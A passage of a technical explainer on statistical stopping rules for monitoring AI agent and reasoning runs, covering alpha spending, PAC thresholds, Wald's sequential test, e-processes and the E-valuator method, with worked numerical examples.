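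Other work holds power fixed and finds less extreme schedules. Zhang cites a 1987 result by Wang and Tsiatis for five looks and 90% power, in which the boundary with the smallest average sample size is close to Pocock's but slightly stricter early on. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rules out heavy early spending of the Pocock type by requiring that the error spent per unit of information never fall as the trial proceeds. They chose this rule because early estimates are unstable.

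The restriction did surprisingly little harm, because a computer also chose when the looks should happen. With three or more looks, the resulting designs had an expected sample no larger than that of the best-timed Pocock design, and their maximum sample was always smaller. Six well-timed analyses cut the expected sample by 23% at 80% power and by 33% at 90% power. Good timing can therefore replace much of the early error spending.

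### When the evidence comes late

All these results assume that evidence accumulates steadily. Halfway through a trial of a useful drug, for example, Z already averages 71% of its expected final value. But if an agent misreads a requirement and writes tidy code, the scores may not show the mistake until a test fails near the end of the run.

A two-look example shows how many more failures a test misses if it uses part of its permitted false-stop rate before failing runs differ from successful ones. Suppose a successful run's scores at the two looks are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A failing run's score has the same distribution at look 1, but is 3 standard deviations higher on average at look 2. The permitted false-stop rate is 5%.

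Let *a* be the share of successful runs that the monitor stops at look 1, and *b* the share of the remaining successful runs that it stops at look 2. The total has to be 5%:

> a + (1 − a) × b = 0.05, so b = (0.05 − a)/(1 − a)

The threshold *c* at look 2 is the value that a standard normal score exceeds with probability *b*. A failing run's score there averages 3, so it exceeds *c* with probability Φ(3 − c). At look 1, failing runs cross only by luck, as often as successful ones do:

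> Power = a + (1 − a) × Φ(3 − c)

If the monitor spends half the error at look 1, *a* is 0.025 and *b* is 0.025/0.975 = 0.0256, which makes the threshold at look 2 equal to 1.949. Of the failing runs that reach look 2, Φ(1.051) = 85.3% cross it. The power is 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.853 = 0.857. The same steps give the other rows:

| Error spent at look 1 (a) | Error rate at look 2 (b) | Threshold at look 2 (c) | Φ(3 − c) | Power | Missed per 1,000 failing runs |
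|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0500 | 1.645 | 0.912 | 0.91 | 88 |
| Half: 0.025 | 0.0256 | 1.949 | 0.853 | 0.86 | 143 |
| Four fifths: 0.040 | 0.0104 | 2.311 | 0.755 | 0.76 | 236 |

All three schedules wrongly stop 50 of every 1,000 successful runs. Moving four fifths of that error to look 1 stops 40 failing runs there, chosen at random, most of which would have been stopped at look 2 anyway. But the monitor then misses 148 more failures. The near-optimal schedule from the simulation by Ham and colleagues puts 90% of its error at look 1, so it would do even worse here.

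The answer changes if failing runs have begun to separate by look 1. Suppose their scores are already 1.5 standard deviations higher at look 1, and still 3 higher at look 2. With half the error allotted to look 1, its threshold is 1.96, and 32% of failing runs cross it. Of the other 68%, 85% are caught at look 2, for a total of 90%. If look 1 comes a quarter of the way through a run and look 2 three quarters of the way, stopping at look 1 saves 75% of the steps and stopping at look 2 saves 25%.

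| Error spent at look 1 | No early signal: failures caught | No early signal: failing runs' steps saved | Early signal: failures caught | Early signal: failing runs' steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 23% | 91% | 23% |
| Half | 86% | 23% | 90% | 39% |
| Four fifths | 76% | 21% | 85% | 41% |

When there is an early signal, using half the allowed error at look 1 lowers power by about one percentage point and saves far more steps. Using a tenth of it there raises power slightly, to 91.8%. Power can rise because the score at look 2 is separate evidence, so a monitor that ignores look 1 loses information. In a trial, the final statistic already contains the early data, so an early look can't raise power.

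The test should therefore spend its allowed error where failing and successful runs have separated, while accounting for the extra steps that waiting uses. Without an early signal, waiting saves more steps and misses fewer failures. With an early signal, the choice between spending half the error early and spending four fifths depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Spending four fifths saves slightly more steps but misses 50% more failures, which isn't worthwhile if each missed failure gives a user a faulty patch.

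### Power and delay

A stopping rule can gain power and still take longer to stop, even in an ordinary trial. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) redesigns a trial of hydrocortisone for severe sepsis, with four interim looks and at most 368 patients. Its rules stop the trial when the calculated probability that the drug helps is high enough.

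With a threshold of 0.992 at every look, the power was 80.1%, and a trial of an effective drug needed 242 patients on average. Raising the threshold to 0.9982 for the first two looks and lowering it to 0.988 for the rest kept the false-positive rate within 2.5% and increased the power to 83.4%. The share of trials that stopped before the end rose from 69% to 73%, but trials stopped later on average, after 256 patients.

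Some rules improve both power and delay. In the same study, an interim rule based on the predicted chance of success at the final analysis reached 83.7% power with an average of 224 patients. A designer therefore has to trade power against delay only after ruling out designs that do worse on both.

Studies of AI runs often report a figure that covers only part of this. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) checks its stopping rule every 250 tokens and defines power as the share of ill-posed questions on which the rule stops the model early, so a stop after 500 tokens counts the same as a stop after 20,000. *BAGEN* (2026) reports savings. It ends an agent's run when the model predicts that the task is infeasible, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the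 highest false-abort rate, 6.6%, while Opus saved 28% with a rate of 2.2%, so part of the difference may come from allowing more false aborts. The savings also don't determine the power, because a monitor could save 28% by stopping 28% of failing runs almost immediately or by stopping every one of them after 72% of its tokens.

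## Can alpha spending set per-step thresholds for AI runs?

Pocock's 2.41 and the other clinical trial thresholds are useless for a verifier score because almost all the assumptions used to calculate them are false for AI runs. The underlying method, which divides a total error rate over first crossings, needs none of those assumptions. A developer with enough finished runs can apply it by counting first crossings.

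### Which trial assumptions fail

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that group sequential tests typically assume the statistics at different looks follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations that depend only on the information fractions. There is no reason to expect a verifier score between 0 and 1 to be normally distributed. The correlations are also a problem. In a trial, the test statistic Z at each look includes all the earlier data, so the correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(t_j/t_k), where t is the information fraction. Some agent monitors read only the most recent steps. Liang and colleagues' monitor reads the latest three steps and runs every three steps, so consecutive looks have no actions in common. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads the latest eight steps and runs after every step, so consecutive looks have seven in common.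 Two monitors on the same agent can therefore have very different correlations between looks, and no formula gives the correlations for either monitor.

An AI run also lacks an information scale. Trial statisticians can sometimes fix a bad one. For rank tests whose variance doesn't grow in proportion to the number of patients, *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008) measures information as the variance so far divided by the variance expected at the end. There is no obvious equivalent for an agent, which may read files for ten steps without revealing anything about how the run will end, then fail one test that reveals nearly everything. The step number can still determine how much of the error budget to release, because a spending function only has to rise from 0 to α, but it can't supply the correlations between steps that are needed to calculate the thresholds.

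It is also hard to tell how far along a run is, because nobody knows in advance how long it will be. Investigators running a trial planned for 690 patients know when they are a quarter of the way through. By contrast, in *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents on crafting and shopping tasks and found that over a third of the runs ended within two rounds of interaction. The monitor therefore has to check runs at fixed step numbers, or after events it can detect, such as a test run.

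The last difference is the hypothesis. "The drug does nothing" fixes a parameter, which determines how Z behaves, whereas "this run will succeed" selects runs by how they end. This selection distorts even a perfect score. Suppose a verifier always gives the true probability of success, and a run is at 0.5. At the next look, its score is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Of the runs that go on to succeed, four fifths pass through 0.8, so their average score at that look is 0.68. Among successful runs, the score therefore tends to rise, and the rise is predictable from the current score, which violates the assumption of independent increments.

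All of this rules out the normal-theory thresholds. The spending equation survives:

> P(no crossing at looks 1 to k−1, and a crossing at look k | the run would succeed) = the share of the error budget planned for look k

A run can first cross a boundary at only one look, so the probabilities of a first crossing at each look add up to the total false-stop rate, however the scores depend on one another. Trial statisticians need normal theory to calculate these probabilities because they can't repeat a trial of an ineffective drug a thousand times. A developer can estimate them by running an agent a thousand times and counting first crossings among the successful runs. Ham and colleagues similarly note that their method for optimising trial thresholds works whenever someone can sample the statistic under both hypotheses, even if it isn't normally distributed.

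### Spending the budget by counting

This example uses 1,000 successful calibration runs, each scored at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, where a high score means danger. Across all four looks, at most 5% of the runs, or 50, may be falsely stopped. The looks are assigned times t = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Time t should reach 1 at the last look, not at the end of the run, because stopping a run at its end saves nothing.

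The Pocock-type function allows the developer to stop 18 runs at the first look. The developer sorts the 1,000 scores at step 10, sets the threshold at the 18th highest, and removes those 18 runs from the sample. At step 20, the developer sorts only the remaining 982 scores and sets the threshold at the 13th highest. The developer then removes 10 runs at the third look and 9 at the fourth.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming type: good runs stopped | Good runs left | Pocock type: good runs stopped | Good runs left |
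|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 18 | 982 |
| Step 20 | 6 | 994 | 13 | 969 |
| Step 30 | 18 | 976 | 10 | 959 |
| Step 40 | 26 | 950 | 9 | 950 |

Sorting only the runs that are left accounts for the overlap between looks, just as it does when statisticians find trial thresholds by simulation.

With 1,000 successful runs, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows the first look, at step 10, to wrongly stop only a tenth of a run, which rounds to zero. The developer would need 10,000 successful runs for that allowance to reach one run. With only 1,000, it makes sense to skip this check and save the compute.

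Runs that finish before a look can't cross its threshold, so the developer leaves them out of the sorting. They still count towards the 1,000, because the false-stop rate is a share of all successful runs. Late looks therefore stop a larger share of the surviving good runs than the table suggests. If only 250 of the 1,000 runs are long enough to reach step 40, the O'Brien–Fleming-type schedule still stops 26 there, so a good run that gets that far has a more than one in ten chance of being stopped at that look, although the overall false-stop rate is 5%. Long successful runs probably come from harder tasks, so a developer who cares about those tasks should cap the share of surviving runs that any one look may stop. If fewer good runs remain at a look than the schedule plans to stop there, the threshold stops every run that reaches the look, just as an ordinary step limit would.

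Liang and colleagues handle short runs a little differently. When setting the threshold, they excluded two of their 76 successful Claude runs, which ended before the first check at step 5. This is conservative, because runs that no check can stop only lower the overall rate at which successful runs are stopped.

Counting false stops on calibration runs also allows the timing of looks to depend on the results so far, which is not allowed in trials. A monitor may look after every failed test, or call an expensive judge only when a cheap score looks bad. This works provided that the developer fixes the rule in advance and replays it on the calibration runs, so that the count includes the false stops it causes.

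### From the calibration runs to new runs

The procedure stops exactly 50 of the 1,000 calibration runs, but it will stop a somewhat different share of new runs because the thresholds depend on which runs were in the calibration sample.

An old result describes how much it varies. *Statistically equivalent blocks* are regions that a statistician makes by cutting off the most extreme observations one at a time. According to *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (2025), Samuel Wilks proposed using them in 1942, Abraham Wald extended them to several dimensions in 1943, and John Tukey named them in 1947. If the order of the cuts doesn't depend on the data, the share of future observations that will fall in m of the blocks follows a known distribution, whatever the distribution of the data:

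> share of future runs in m blocks ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m)

Removing runs look by look is an example of this. The first 18 cuts use the score at step 10, the next 13 use the score at step 20, and so on. With m = 50 and n = 1,000, the false-stop rate on new runs averages 5.0%, but it is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration samples. It exceeds 5% for almost half of all calibration samples. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% must plan for 39 stops instead of 50. The Pocock-type schedule then becomes 14, 10, 8 and 7 stops.

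This assumes that the scores have no ties and that the new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. (A later section covers changed conditions.) It also assumes that the developer chose the looks and their shares before seeing the calibration scores. Most developers will instead try several schedules and keep the one that saves the most, so its success will be partly due to luck.

To measure how much luck affects the choice of error budgets, Ruan and colleagues ran a search on 20 random splits of the data. For each split, their program tried 46,656 combinations of error budgets on one set of runs and kept the best one that met the target false-stop rate. Depending on the target, the chosen combination exceeded that rate on fresh runs in 6 to 12 of the 20 splits. Requiring a safety margin of two percentage points during the search reduced this to at most 4.

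The cleaner remedy is to divide the calibration runs into two parts. The developer uses the first part to choose the shape of the boundary, with as much trial and error as desired, and the second part only to set its height. Suppose the shape is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78 at the four looks, and a fresh successful run scores 0.45, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.39. Dividing each score by its threshold gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5. The maximum is 0.8, so this run would cross the boundary only if the developer lowered every threshold to 80% of its original value or less.

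Each fresh run gives one such maximum, and the developer picks a multiplier so that only the permitted number of these maximums exceed it. If the multiplier is 1.04, the final thresholds are 0.94, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.81. If a multiplier would push a threshold above 1, which no score can reach, the developer can convert the scores to a wider scale first, for example from probabilities to log odds.

### Calibration on the maximum over steps

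Taking the maximum score in each run reduces its many looks to one number. A run crosses a flat threshold at some look if and only if its maximum does. Liang and colleagues' 90 successful GPT runs had 348 looks in total. With a threshold that 5% of the looks exceeded, 17 scores would have crossed. If each had come from a different run, the false-stop rate would have been 19%. Liang and colleagues avoided this by ranking the 90 maxima instead.

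The method from Sadhuka and colleagues adds a guarantee. They call it *probably approximately correct* (PAC) thresholding, and it has two settings: α, the permitted false-stop rate, and δ, the permitted chance that an unlucky calibration sample leads to a higher rate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the n successful calibration runs, and record the highest value that each one reaches at any step.
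2. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count with n trials and success probability 1 − α has at most a δ chance of reaching k.
4. Use the k-th lowest maximum as the threshold, and stop a new run when it exceeds that value.

Their Proposition 1 states the result:

> P(false-stop rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration runs. The proof is short. Let q be the ideal threshold, which a share α of all successful runs would exceed. The algorithm's threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below q. Each one does so with a probability of at most 1 − α, and step 3 chose k to make that many unlikely.

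The argument does not require a normal distribution, independence between steps or a fixed length. The value at each step can be any fixed function of the scores so far: the raw score, the score divided by a boundary's shape, a count of past alarms, or the learned measure of evidence that Sadhuka and colleagues prefer (explained in the next section). If the developer learns the function from data, the runs used to learn it must be separate from the runs used to set the threshold.

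The guarantee requires a minimum number of successes. If even the highest of the n maxima might be too low, no finite threshold is safe, and the algorithm returns infinity, so the monitor never stops anything. This happens unless (1 − α)^n is at most δ:

> n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 successful runs, none of which may exceed the threshold. Ruan and colleagues derive the same requirement for their own guarantee. At 95% confidence, a 2% limit needs 149 successful runs and a 1% limit needs 299, however good the scores are. These counts exclude failed runs, so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs about 600 runs in total to support a 2% limit.

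Schirmer and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It limits the false-stop rate on average over calibration samples. If a threshold would stop b of n successful calibration runs, (b + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed the limit. For a 5% limit, 19 successful runs are enough to set a threshold.

| Rule for a 5% limit | Runs it may stop out of 90 | Out of 1,000 | Guarantee for similar new runs |
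|---|---|---|---|
| Match 5% on the calibration runs (Liang and colleagues) | 4 | 50 | None |
| Average control (Schirmer and colleagues) | 3 | 49 | At most 5% on average |
| PAC threshold, δ = 0.05 (Sadhuka and colleagues) | 0 | 38 | At most 5% for 95% of calibration samples |

The PAC threshold equals the 39th-highest maximum, with 38 runs above it, so it agrees with the plan for 39 stops. The choice of rule hardly matters with 1,000 runs, but it matters a great deal with 90. With 90, the Liang rule gives an average false-stop rate of 5.5% on similar runs, and the rate would be above 5% for slightly more than half of calibration samples. Even so, an unlucky sample of 90 can't explain the 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

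### How existing monitors spend their error budgets

A constant threshold also spends the alpha budget, but the developer doesn't choose how much is spent at each look. It resembles Pocock's boundary only if good runs have similar scores at every look. If good runs look chaotic early on, most false stops will happen early, perhaps before failing runs look any different. A developer can check this by counting how many calibration runs first cross the threshold at each look. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their constant threshold does not account for how the score may depend on the step, and they leave per-step thresholds to future work.

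Wang and colleagues come closer to a deliberate schedule. Their monitor never stops a run in its first 20 steps, out of at most 100, because early scores are noisy. This amounts to spending no alpha on those steps. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function spends almost none that early, about 0.001% out of 5% by a fifth of the way through. After step 20, the monitor stops a run once it has raised a set number of alarms, either in total or in a row. Wang and colleagues searched for the settings that caught the most failures within a limit on false stops. They counted false stops per run, so the limit covers all the looks together.

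A different kind of schedule is necessary when the number of tests has no upper limit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, stop a text once it appears to contain enough information for an answer, so a false stop here means stopping too soon. Their method compares the model's token probabilities with those of a deliberately weakened version and accumulates the difference as evidence. When the character of the text drifts, the method discards the evidence and starts again with a smaller error budget. The j-th segment gets

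> δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the budgets add up to at most δ however many resets there are. With a total of 10%, the first segment gets 6.1%, the second 1.5% and the fifth 0.24%. The evidence needed to stop rises from 16.4 in the first segment to 411 in the fifth. The drawback is that the first segment always gets 61% of the budget, even when a different split would work better.

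Such a sum is only as reliable as the test within each segment. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Shihab and colleagues found that 12.4% of stops were premature when they used their variance estimates unadjusted, which exceeded the 10% limit. After they inflated the estimates, 8.3% of stops were premature.

### The nearest thing to Lan–DeMets spending

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to use Lan–DeMets spending to set thresholds at successive points in a language model's run. Some papers apply similar ideas to other sequences. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides an error budget among the successive changes an agent proposes to itself, and warns that later proposals need more data because they get less of the budget. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides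 an error limit between the two stages of a security pipeline. An equal split worked best at a limit of 5%, but at 10% it did no better than giving the first stage more.

Ruan and colleagues come closest to using alpha spending this way. They place a gate at each of an agent's first six rounds, where a simple classifier estimates the risk of failure from the model's internal activations. Each gate has its own error budget and threshold, and the method limits the total false-stop rate across all six.

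Unlike alpha spending, Ruan and colleagues' method counts each gate's budget against all the successful runs still going at that round, including those that an earlier gate would already have stopped. Two gates may pick some of the same runs, so the budgets don't add up to the total, and Ruan and colleagues have to replay all the gates together to find combinations that work. They can then test the chosen combination once on fresh runs. If it fails, the monitor stops nothing, whereas rescaling the boundary on the same fresh runs would usually have produced a usable monitor.

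In the experiments, token savings depended heavily on how the budget was divided. With a 10% limit on false stops, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the crafting tasks saved 60% of its tokens with the searched budgets, 40% with the best single gate, and 8% with equal budgets at all six gates. For a small Llama model on the shopping tasks, the corresponding savings were 25%, 3% and zero. In those tasks, the activations contained little useful information before the third round, so any budget assigned to earlier rounds was wasted.

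Equal budgets probably work better than this comparison suggests. Ruan and colleagues require 95% confidence at each gate separately. Split equally among six gates, a 10% limit allows about 1.7% per gate, which takes 179 successful runs to support. They had only about 160 calibration runs per setting, including failures, so their method had to disable gates with such small budgets. Counting first crossings requires 95% confidence only for the total. With 100 successful calibration runs and a 10% limit, a developer could distribute five cuts over the six gates in any pattern chosen beforehand and still have 95% confidence in the limit.

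## Can a monitor check after every step without a fixed schedule?

Alpha spending requires deciding in advance how to divide the permitted false stops among the looks. In an older method that needs no such division, the monitor updates a number after every step that measures how much better the observations fit a failing run than a successful one. It stops the run if the number reaches a threshold, which is the same whether the monitor checks ten times or ten thousand.

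### Wald's test

Wald published the method in 1945 as the *sequential probability ratio test*. In its basic form, the observations x₁, x₂, … are independent, and the tester knows how likely each value is in a good run and in a bad one. The evidence after t steps is the likelihood ratio:

> Λ(t) = [p_bad(x₁) × … × p_bad(x_t)] / [p_good(x₁) × … × p_good(x_t)]

It starts at 1. If it rises to an upper threshold A, the test rejects "this run will succeed". If it falls to a lower threshold B, the test accepts that hypothesis. Anywhere in between, the tester takes another observation. For a type I error of α and a type II error of β, Wald proposed:

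> A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 18 and B is 0.105. To derive A, suppose the ratio equals exactly A whenever the test rejects a run. Every sequence of observations that ends in rejection is then A times as likely in a bad run as in a good one. The share of bad runs rejected, 1 − β, is therefore A times the share of good runs rejected, α, which gives 1 − β = A × α. The same reasoning at the lower threshold gives β = B × (1 − α).

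In practice, evidence moves in jumps and usually lands beyond the threshold, which statisticians call *overshoot*. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that even with overshoot, Wald's thresholds keep the sum of the two error rates to at most α + β, but either rate can slightly exceed its own target. In the example, the type I error could be as high as 5.6% and the type II error as high as 10.5%. Thresholds of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.1, keep both within their targets.

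Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. That result assumes the tester can keep collecting data until the ratio crosses a threshold. An agent run may end before that happens, so a monitor can't rely on the test's intended β.

The lower threshold would let a monitor save money by no longer checking a run that looks good, but the monitor would then miss any later failure. Setting β to 0 removes the lower threshold and makes the upper one 1/α.

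### Following a run to the threshold of 20

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the steps in good runs and 30% of those in bad runs, independently from step to step. A flag is three times as likely in a bad run, so it multiplies the evidence by 3. An unflagged step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20.

| Step | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.78 |
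| 2 | flag | 2.33 |
| 3 | flag | 7.00 |
| 4 | clean | 5.44 |
| 5 | clean | 4.23 |
| 6 | flag | 12.70 |
| 7 | clean | 9.88 |
| 8 | flag | 29.64: stop |

Even in a good run, one step in ten gets flagged, so no single flag would have justified stopping this one. Four flags in eight steps are much less likely in a good run.

The threshold of 20 works because, in a good run, the expected value of the evidence after the next step equals its current value, however high that is. The next step multiplies the evidence by 3 with probability 0.1 and by 0.778 with probability 0.9, so the average factor is 1.

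This makes it an *e-process*: a running number that is never negative and whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever someone stops, even if they choose the moment by watching the data. Jean Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to every e-process:

> P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α | the run would succeed) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the monitor stops each good run the first time its evidence reaches 20 and lets the other good runs finish. The expected evidence when a run stops or finishes is at most 1. If a share p of good runs reach 20, they contribute at least 20p to that expected value, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. Markov's inequality makes the same argument for a single moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this result as extending it to all moments at once. Polson,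 Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) note in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the result controls the type I error without alpha spending or a planned sample size.

If all runs last 20 steps, an exact calculation shows that this monitor stops 2.1% of good runs and 62% of bad ones.

The guarantee can fail when steps are dependent. Suppose an error message stays on the agent's screen for three steps, so that flags always come in blocks of three. If each block of three steps in a good run has a 10% chance of being flagged, the monitor still flags 10% of steps, but one harmless error now multiplies the evidence by 27 instead of 3. As a result, 10% of good runs cross the threshold within three steps, which is already twice the permitted total.

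The remedy is to calculate each factor from what has happened so far. After the first flag in a block, the next two are certain in both good and bad runs, so each should multiply the evidence by 1. Polson and colleagues show that a product of such history-dependent ratios is still an e-process. Dependence therefore does no harm if the monitor models it correctly.

### E-valuator

Nobody can write down how a verifier's scores depend on one another over a run. Sadhuka and colleagues try to learn it from finished runs with a method they call E-valuator. Its evidence is the density ratio of the whole score history:

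> M(t) = p(scores up to step t | the run fails) / p(scores up to step t | the run succeeds)

If these densities were known exactly, M would be an e-process for the hypothesis "this run will succeed", however the scores depend on each other. It would also be the best e-process, in that its average logarithm over failing runs would be at least as high as any other's.

Estimating the density of a sequence of scores is hard, but Bayes' rule turns the ratio into an ordinary prediction problem:

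> M(t) = [P(fail | scores so far) / P(succeed | scores so far)] × [P(succeed) / P(fail)]

Suppose 60% of all runs succeed, and a classifier estimates from the first four scores that the current run has a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying by the overall odds of success, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, gives evidence of 6.

Sadhuka and colleagues train one such classifier for each step, a logistic regression on all the scores up to that point. Each classifier learns only from runs that reached its step, so reaching that step also counts as evidence.

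If the verifier were ideal, so that its latest score was the true probability of success given everything so far, M would depend only on that score and the overall success rate. With a threshold of 20, the monitor would stop a run when its chance of success fell to 31% if nine in ten runs succeed, to 4.8% if half do, and to 1.6% if a quarter do. When most runs succeed, low scores are rare among the successful ones, so the monitor can stop at a higher score. Accumulating evidence from past scores helps only because real verifiers fall short of this ideal.

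#### Why an estimated ratio loses the guarantee

Ville's inequality requires the expected evidence in good runs to be at most 1, and a small error in the estimated ratio can push it above 1. In the flag example, suppose the monitor flags 15% of the steps in good runs, but the developer believes the figure is 10% and keeps the factors 3 and 0.78. The average factor per step is then 1.11 instead of 1, which compounds over 20 steps to an expected evidence of 8.2. The monitor stops 9.4% of good 20-step runs instead of 2.1%.

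E-valuator therefore calibrates its threshold instead of using 1/α. It splits the calibration runs in half, learns the ratio from one half, and sets the threshold by applying the probably approximately correct (PAC) procedure from the previous section to the highest ratio that each successful run in the other half reaches. A poor ratio reduces power, but the guarantee on false stops still holds because it depends only on calibrating with these highest ratios.

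#### The experiments

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Aviary and OctoTools call tools such as a search function, while Claude Sonnet 4 reasons step by step. The verifiers were mediocre on all six datasets (the AUROC is an average over all steps):

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.700 |
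| MATH (competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM | 0.692 |
| HotpotQA | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.654 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM | 0.624 |
| GSM8K | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.602 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM | 0.592 |

The experiments used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, repeated over 50 random splits. There were four baselines. The *raw verifier* stops a run when its score, read as a probability of success, falls below α. The *calibrated verifier* does the same after adjusting the scores to match observed success rates. The *PAC verifier* applies the PAC threshold directly to the raw scores. *Randomized Ville* uses the estimated density ratio with the theoretical threshold 1/α, except at the last step, where it multiplies the threshold by a random number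 between 0 and 1 to catch a few more failures.

On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-stop rate of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False-stop rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| PAC verifier | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator had the highest power of the methods that kept to the limit. The comparison is a little unfair to the PAC verifier, which wrongly stopped only 12% of good runs when it was allowed 40%. (The judge may have given many runs the same round-number score, in which case no threshold would come close to the limit.) But E-valuator still catches more failures when the rates of wrongful stops are matched. If a developer applied the raw verifier's rule to a random 40% of runs and the PAC verifier's rule to the rest, this would wrongly stop about 31% of good runs, the same as E-valuator, and catch about 55%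 of failures instead of 78%. The score history therefore contained information that a flat threshold on the latest score missed.

Randomized Ville exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets and stayed within it on MedQA and GSM8K. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the violations to errors in the estimated ratios.

The token savings were less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The agent therefore used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer, which hardly justifies losing one correct answer in seven. Simple thresholds needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. On the dataset where it did best, E-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or 11% fewer per correct answer.

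Many of the stops on MATH came after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this to mean that the agent's first action matters a great deal. It could also mean that the first score mostly reflects how hard the problem is, in which case the method is closer to filtering problems than to monitoring runs.

They found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough calibration data for good results. With only 100, the estimated ratios were noisier and the results varied more. Replacing the logistic regression classifier with a support vector machine made little difference on MATH.

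### One threshold on the same scores

To test whether the density ratio is worth computing, Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. One version used the theoretical threshold 1/α, and the other used the PAC threshold. They set the single threshold in two ways, to control the false-stop rate either on average or with high probability. All the monitors received the same scores and had access to the same calibration runs.

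The first test used MATH problems, with a newer PRM than Sadhuka and colleagues used. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The high-probability version of the single threshold had about the same power as E-valuator with the PAC threshold, and the version that controls the average had slightly more. Both single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than either version of E-valuator.

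The version with 1/α had the highest power at low permitted rates, but on Mistral it exceeded its limit at both 5% and 10%, the rates a developer would most likely want. It was the only method to exceed its limit.

On harmful text, the method with the highest power depended on the dataset. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and the verifier was a classifier trained on that dataset to detect harm token by token. The single thresholds had the highest power there, close to 100%. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful answers over several turns, E-valuator with the PAC threshold had the highest power, but no method reached 80% with the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard as the verifier. The single thresholds again gave earlier alarms on both datasets.

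This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator stopped failing runs on MATH after 5.5 steps on average and that every baseline took at least 6.8, at a permitted rate of 30%. The models and verifiers differed, and the measure of delay used by Schirmer and colleagues can also make a monitor with higher power look slower, because it covers only the failures that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches five failures halfway through, and another catches the same five at the same point plus three difficult ones at 90% of their length. The second monitor's average delay is 65% instead of 50%, even though it is no slower on any run.

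Using better scores helped more than using a better statistical method. Power dropped sharply for all four monitors when token probabilities replaced the PRM (described in the first section), and learning a density ratio from the token probabilities did not make up for the missing information. A developer with limited time should probably improve the verifier before replacing a simple threshold.

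### Why 1/α is too strict for short runs

In the flag example, Ville's inequality allows 5% of good runs to cross the threshold, but only 2.1% do so within 20 steps. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show where the rest goes. For a threshold b and a run of N steps:

> 1 = b × P(crossing by step N) + overshoot + predictable decrease + remainder

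All four terms are averages over good runs. Overshoot is the evidence beyond b when the evidence crosses it. Predictable decrease is how much the evidence is expected to fall, which is zero for an exact likelihood ratio. The remainder is the evidence left in runs that end without crossing. With b = 20 and N = 20, the terms in the flag example are 0.42 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.38 = 1. Dividing by 20 splits the 5% allowance into 2.1 points of actual false stops, 1.0 point lost to overshoot and 1.9 points lost to runs that end without crossing. For a likelihood ratio, the remainder also equals the share of bad runs that the monitor misses, here 38%.

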